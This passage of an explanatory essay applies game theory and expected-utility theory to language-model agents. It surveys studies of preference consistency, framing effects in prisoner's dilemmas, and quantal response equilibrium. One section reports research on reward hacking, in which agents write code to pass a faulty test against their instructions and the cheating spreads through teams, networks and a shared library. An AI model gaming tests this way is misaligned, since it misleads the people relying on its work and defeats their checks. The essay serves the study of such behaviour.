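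However, Ajayi and colleagues used a very strict test. One small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, even though a curve without dips would still fit the answers closely. Mazeika and colleagues can also be right, because they asked whether one ranking predicts most of a model's choices, not whether it ever fails. The 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* are better evidence on the effect of scale than three sizes of GPT-5.4.

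Reasoning also seems to affect how models choose between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, presented in different ways. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a player that maximises expected money, compared with less than 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Reordering the options or describing them as losses changed the conversational models' choices but hardly affected the reasoning models'. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematics accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of model. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, modelled on ones that people are known to get wrong.

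*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four axioms directly. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often, and models that answered without reasoning often broke even basic ones. But reasoning gave little protection against emotional prompts. A reasoning model told to feel mildly afraid refused every gamble.

Another difficulty is that agents like Ana's have to guess somebody else's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. No single utility function could reproduce any model's answers well. If Ana's agent relied on such judgments, the payoffs it pursued would depend on which questions it used to estimate them.

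### The same game in different words

Game theory usually assumes that the players agree on what game they are playing, and that each knows the others agree. Tagiew shows how easily this assumption fails with the example of a poker player, Alice, who has cards hidden in her sleeve. Her opponent, Bob, plays ordinary poker, while Alice plays a larger game in which she expects him to be wrong about the rules. Bob may suspect this, and Alice may suspect that he suspects it, so the game that would describe all their beliefs can grow without limit.

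Two language-model agents can misread each other even when neither cheats, because the wording of a game affects how they play it. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 1,535 scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. In the prisoner's dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time. When the models saw the payoffs without a story, they played the equilibrium, which is to defect, 91% of the time. They also played the equilibrium more often when numbers were added to the stories.

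In another set of scenarios, two agents had to choose the same option without communicating. They succeeded 85% of the time, but randomising the order of the options lowered this by 10.5 percentage points. The agents had partly relied on picking the first option, which works only if both see the options in the same order.

A defender of the theory can say that the stories change the payoffs. This is reasonable for autonomous weapons, since an agent playing a defence minister may care about civilians, who don't appear in a two-player payoff table. It works less well when only the presentation changes. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when a plain prompt described their character, and 23.0% when a more descriptive prompt described the same character.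 No two descriptions have exactly the same connotations, but it is hard to explain a difference of 75 percentage points that way.

The effect was only 27 points when GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies. Two agents that react to each other can turn a slight difference in willingness to cooperate into a large one, although the effect shrank for DeepSeek's model. Rewording the game itself mattered less, changing cooperation by up to 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the older *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), retelling a public goods game as a community project made no significant difference to the two models tested. Agents vary a great deal in their sensitivity to wording, so a designer has to test the particular model and prompt.

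### How cheating spreads among agents

A payoff table lists every option in advance and gives each one a fixed payoff. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents in a situation that fits neither assumption well. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or stop and report the fault. It could also write code just to pass the test, which its instructions forbade. Researchers call this kind of cheating *reward hacking*.

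When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

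Part of this looks like sensible learning. An accepted cheat is evidence that nobody enforces the rule, and a player in a Bayesian game would take that into account. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. But most agents also copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected, even though evidence of enforcement should make cheating rarer than an empty record does. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a method, since every honest solution failed the faulty test and the cheat passed it. In game-theoretic terms, seeing the cheat may have added an option that many agents hadn't considered.

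Rejection by an AI reviewer looked somewhat more effective. The reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. That is about the same as the first-round rate in the teams, so seeing the rejected cheats may have done little to increase cheating.

The agents' behaviour also depended on their history. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. Fresh agents that took over with only the notes of an agent that had seen the cheat cheated 39% of the time, so the effect stayed mostly within one conversation.

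Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Over three further rounds, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%, or to only 12% if honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, nobody cheated. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% if the cheat had already been marked as accepted before the warning. A marketplace that lets agents see one another's work should therefore check it before marking it as accepted.

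These results don't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes cheating that nobody planted, in a DeepMind study where 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the scoring system, and the trick spread through a shared library and then through messages. Some agents adopted it because they were competing, while others reported it.

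### Whether exploitation will make agents consistent

Defenders of expected utility can treat inconsistent preferences as a temporary fault, since developers who want competent agents will presumably train them away. Such preferences can lose an agent money. Suppose an agent prefers a morning delivery slot to an afternoon one, afternoon to evening, and evening to morning, and will pay $1 for each switch to a slot it prefers. A trader can move it from evening to afternoon, then to morning, then back to evening, leaving it with its original slot and $3 less.

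People who choose as Allais described face a similar risk. Suppose somebody holds option C and pays a franc to swap it for D. Both options share an 89% chance of nothing, and a draw now settles whether it comes up. If it doesn't, D has become a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million francs, and C would have been a certain 100 million. Somebody who values certainty enough may pay another franc to switch back. Either way, they end up with what C would have given them, minus what they paid. They could avoid the loss by keeping to their original plan, as Garrabrant's married couple would.

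Bales examines this argument as a prediction about AI systems with at least human-level abilities. It assumes that breaking any of the four axioms makes an agent exploitable, and that advanced systems won't be exploitable. The prediction is useful only if it also helps to know that a system maximises expected utility. Bales finds that the first assumption fails, because nobody has shown that breaking the continuity axiom leads to a guaranteed loss.

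For example, suppose a clinic's agent prefers saving $2 to saving $1, but won't accept even the smallest risk of a patient's death for the extra dollar. This breaks the continuity axiom. The agent would pay a penny to reduce the risk from one in a million to zero, and the same penny if the risk were one in a trillion. That may be a poor use of money, but the agent gets something in return, so it hasn't been trapped into a certain loss. Its operator might even want it to behave this way. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also denies that the argument works for the completeness axiom, though Bales suspects that it does. Bales concludes that asking what goals a system will develop can be more useful than modelling how it makes decisions.

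Another weakness is that training corrects only the inconsistencies that lower an agent's reward during training. Vaid's agents passed more of the visible tests by cheating, so rewarding them for passing those tests would strengthen the habit. Inconsistent agents can also lose money without trading in a circle. If an agent tends to choose the first option on a list, a seller can put the most expensive one first. This is closer to what Wiener had in mind, since the seller only needs to predict the agent's mistake.

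### Allowing for mistakes

Economists have a way to keep payoffs in the theory while allowing for mistakes. *Quantal response*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed into an equilibrium theory in 1995, uses the logit choice rule that Guo and colleagues applied to coalitions. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(λ × payoff):

P(a) = exp(λ · u(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ · u(b)),

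where the sum covers all the options. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, it gets closer to always choosing the best option. Guo and colleagues put λ at about 6.7 for GPT-4 and 4.5 for Llama 3 in their coalition experiment. With two options whose payoffs differ by 0.2, an agent with λ = 6.7 chooses the better one with probability

1/(1 + e^(−6.7 × 0.2)) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.34)) ≈ 0.79.

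| Difference in payoff | λ = 4.5 | λ = 6.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 56% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 71% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 97% |

These values of λ apply only to old models and to that experiment's payoff scale. If we measured the payoffs in units a hundred times smaller, λ would have to be a hundred times smaller too.

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player also allows for the others' mistakes. In the book swap, keeping pays 1 + s more than sending if the other agent sends with probability s. With λ = 1, the equilibrium condition is s = 1/(1 + e^(1 + s)), so each agent sends about 23% of the time, although the Nash equilibrium is never to send. A designer may also need to set a larger deposit for such agents. A deposit of 2.5 makes sending the dominant strategy, so perfect players would always send, but these agents would send only 69% of the time. A deposit of 5 would raise this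 to 95%.

Quantal response can't explain every departure from equilibrium, however, because it never makes the worse of two options more likely than the better one. Under this model, two agents choosing independently in a prisoner's dilemma would both cooperate at most 25% of the time, whatever the value of λ. In the scenarios of Cobben and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated 98% of the time. They must have had some goal other than maximising the payoffs in the table, because random mistakes in pursuing that goal can't explain such a high rate.

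The formula also depends on how we count the options. Suppose the worse of two options, 0.2 below the better one, is listed twice in different words. With λ = 6.7, the chance of choosing the better option falls from 79% to 66%, although the actual options are the same. This matters for language-model agents, which can phrase the same offer in many ways. The formula also implies that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely formed preference cycles but broke a closely related condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, more than any other it tested.

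Vaid's results cause a different problem. For an agent to go from cheating 7% of the time to 94%, λ multiplied by the advantage of cheating has to rise from about −2.6 to 2.8. We can fit each figure once we know it, but the formula doesn't explain why seeing a teammate's cheating accepted should change that product. Mistakes caused by wording also may not be independent. If a thousand agents on the same model each have an independent 79% chance of choosing well, about 790 will do so, but if they all misread the same sentence, there may be none who do.

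The model gives zero probability to any option the modeller didn't list, however small λ is. A model of Vaid's experiment that listed only "submit correct code" and "report the fault" would rule out cheating, even for an agent that chose at random. The modeller could add "something else" as an option, but would then have to assign a payoff to an action that nobody has described.
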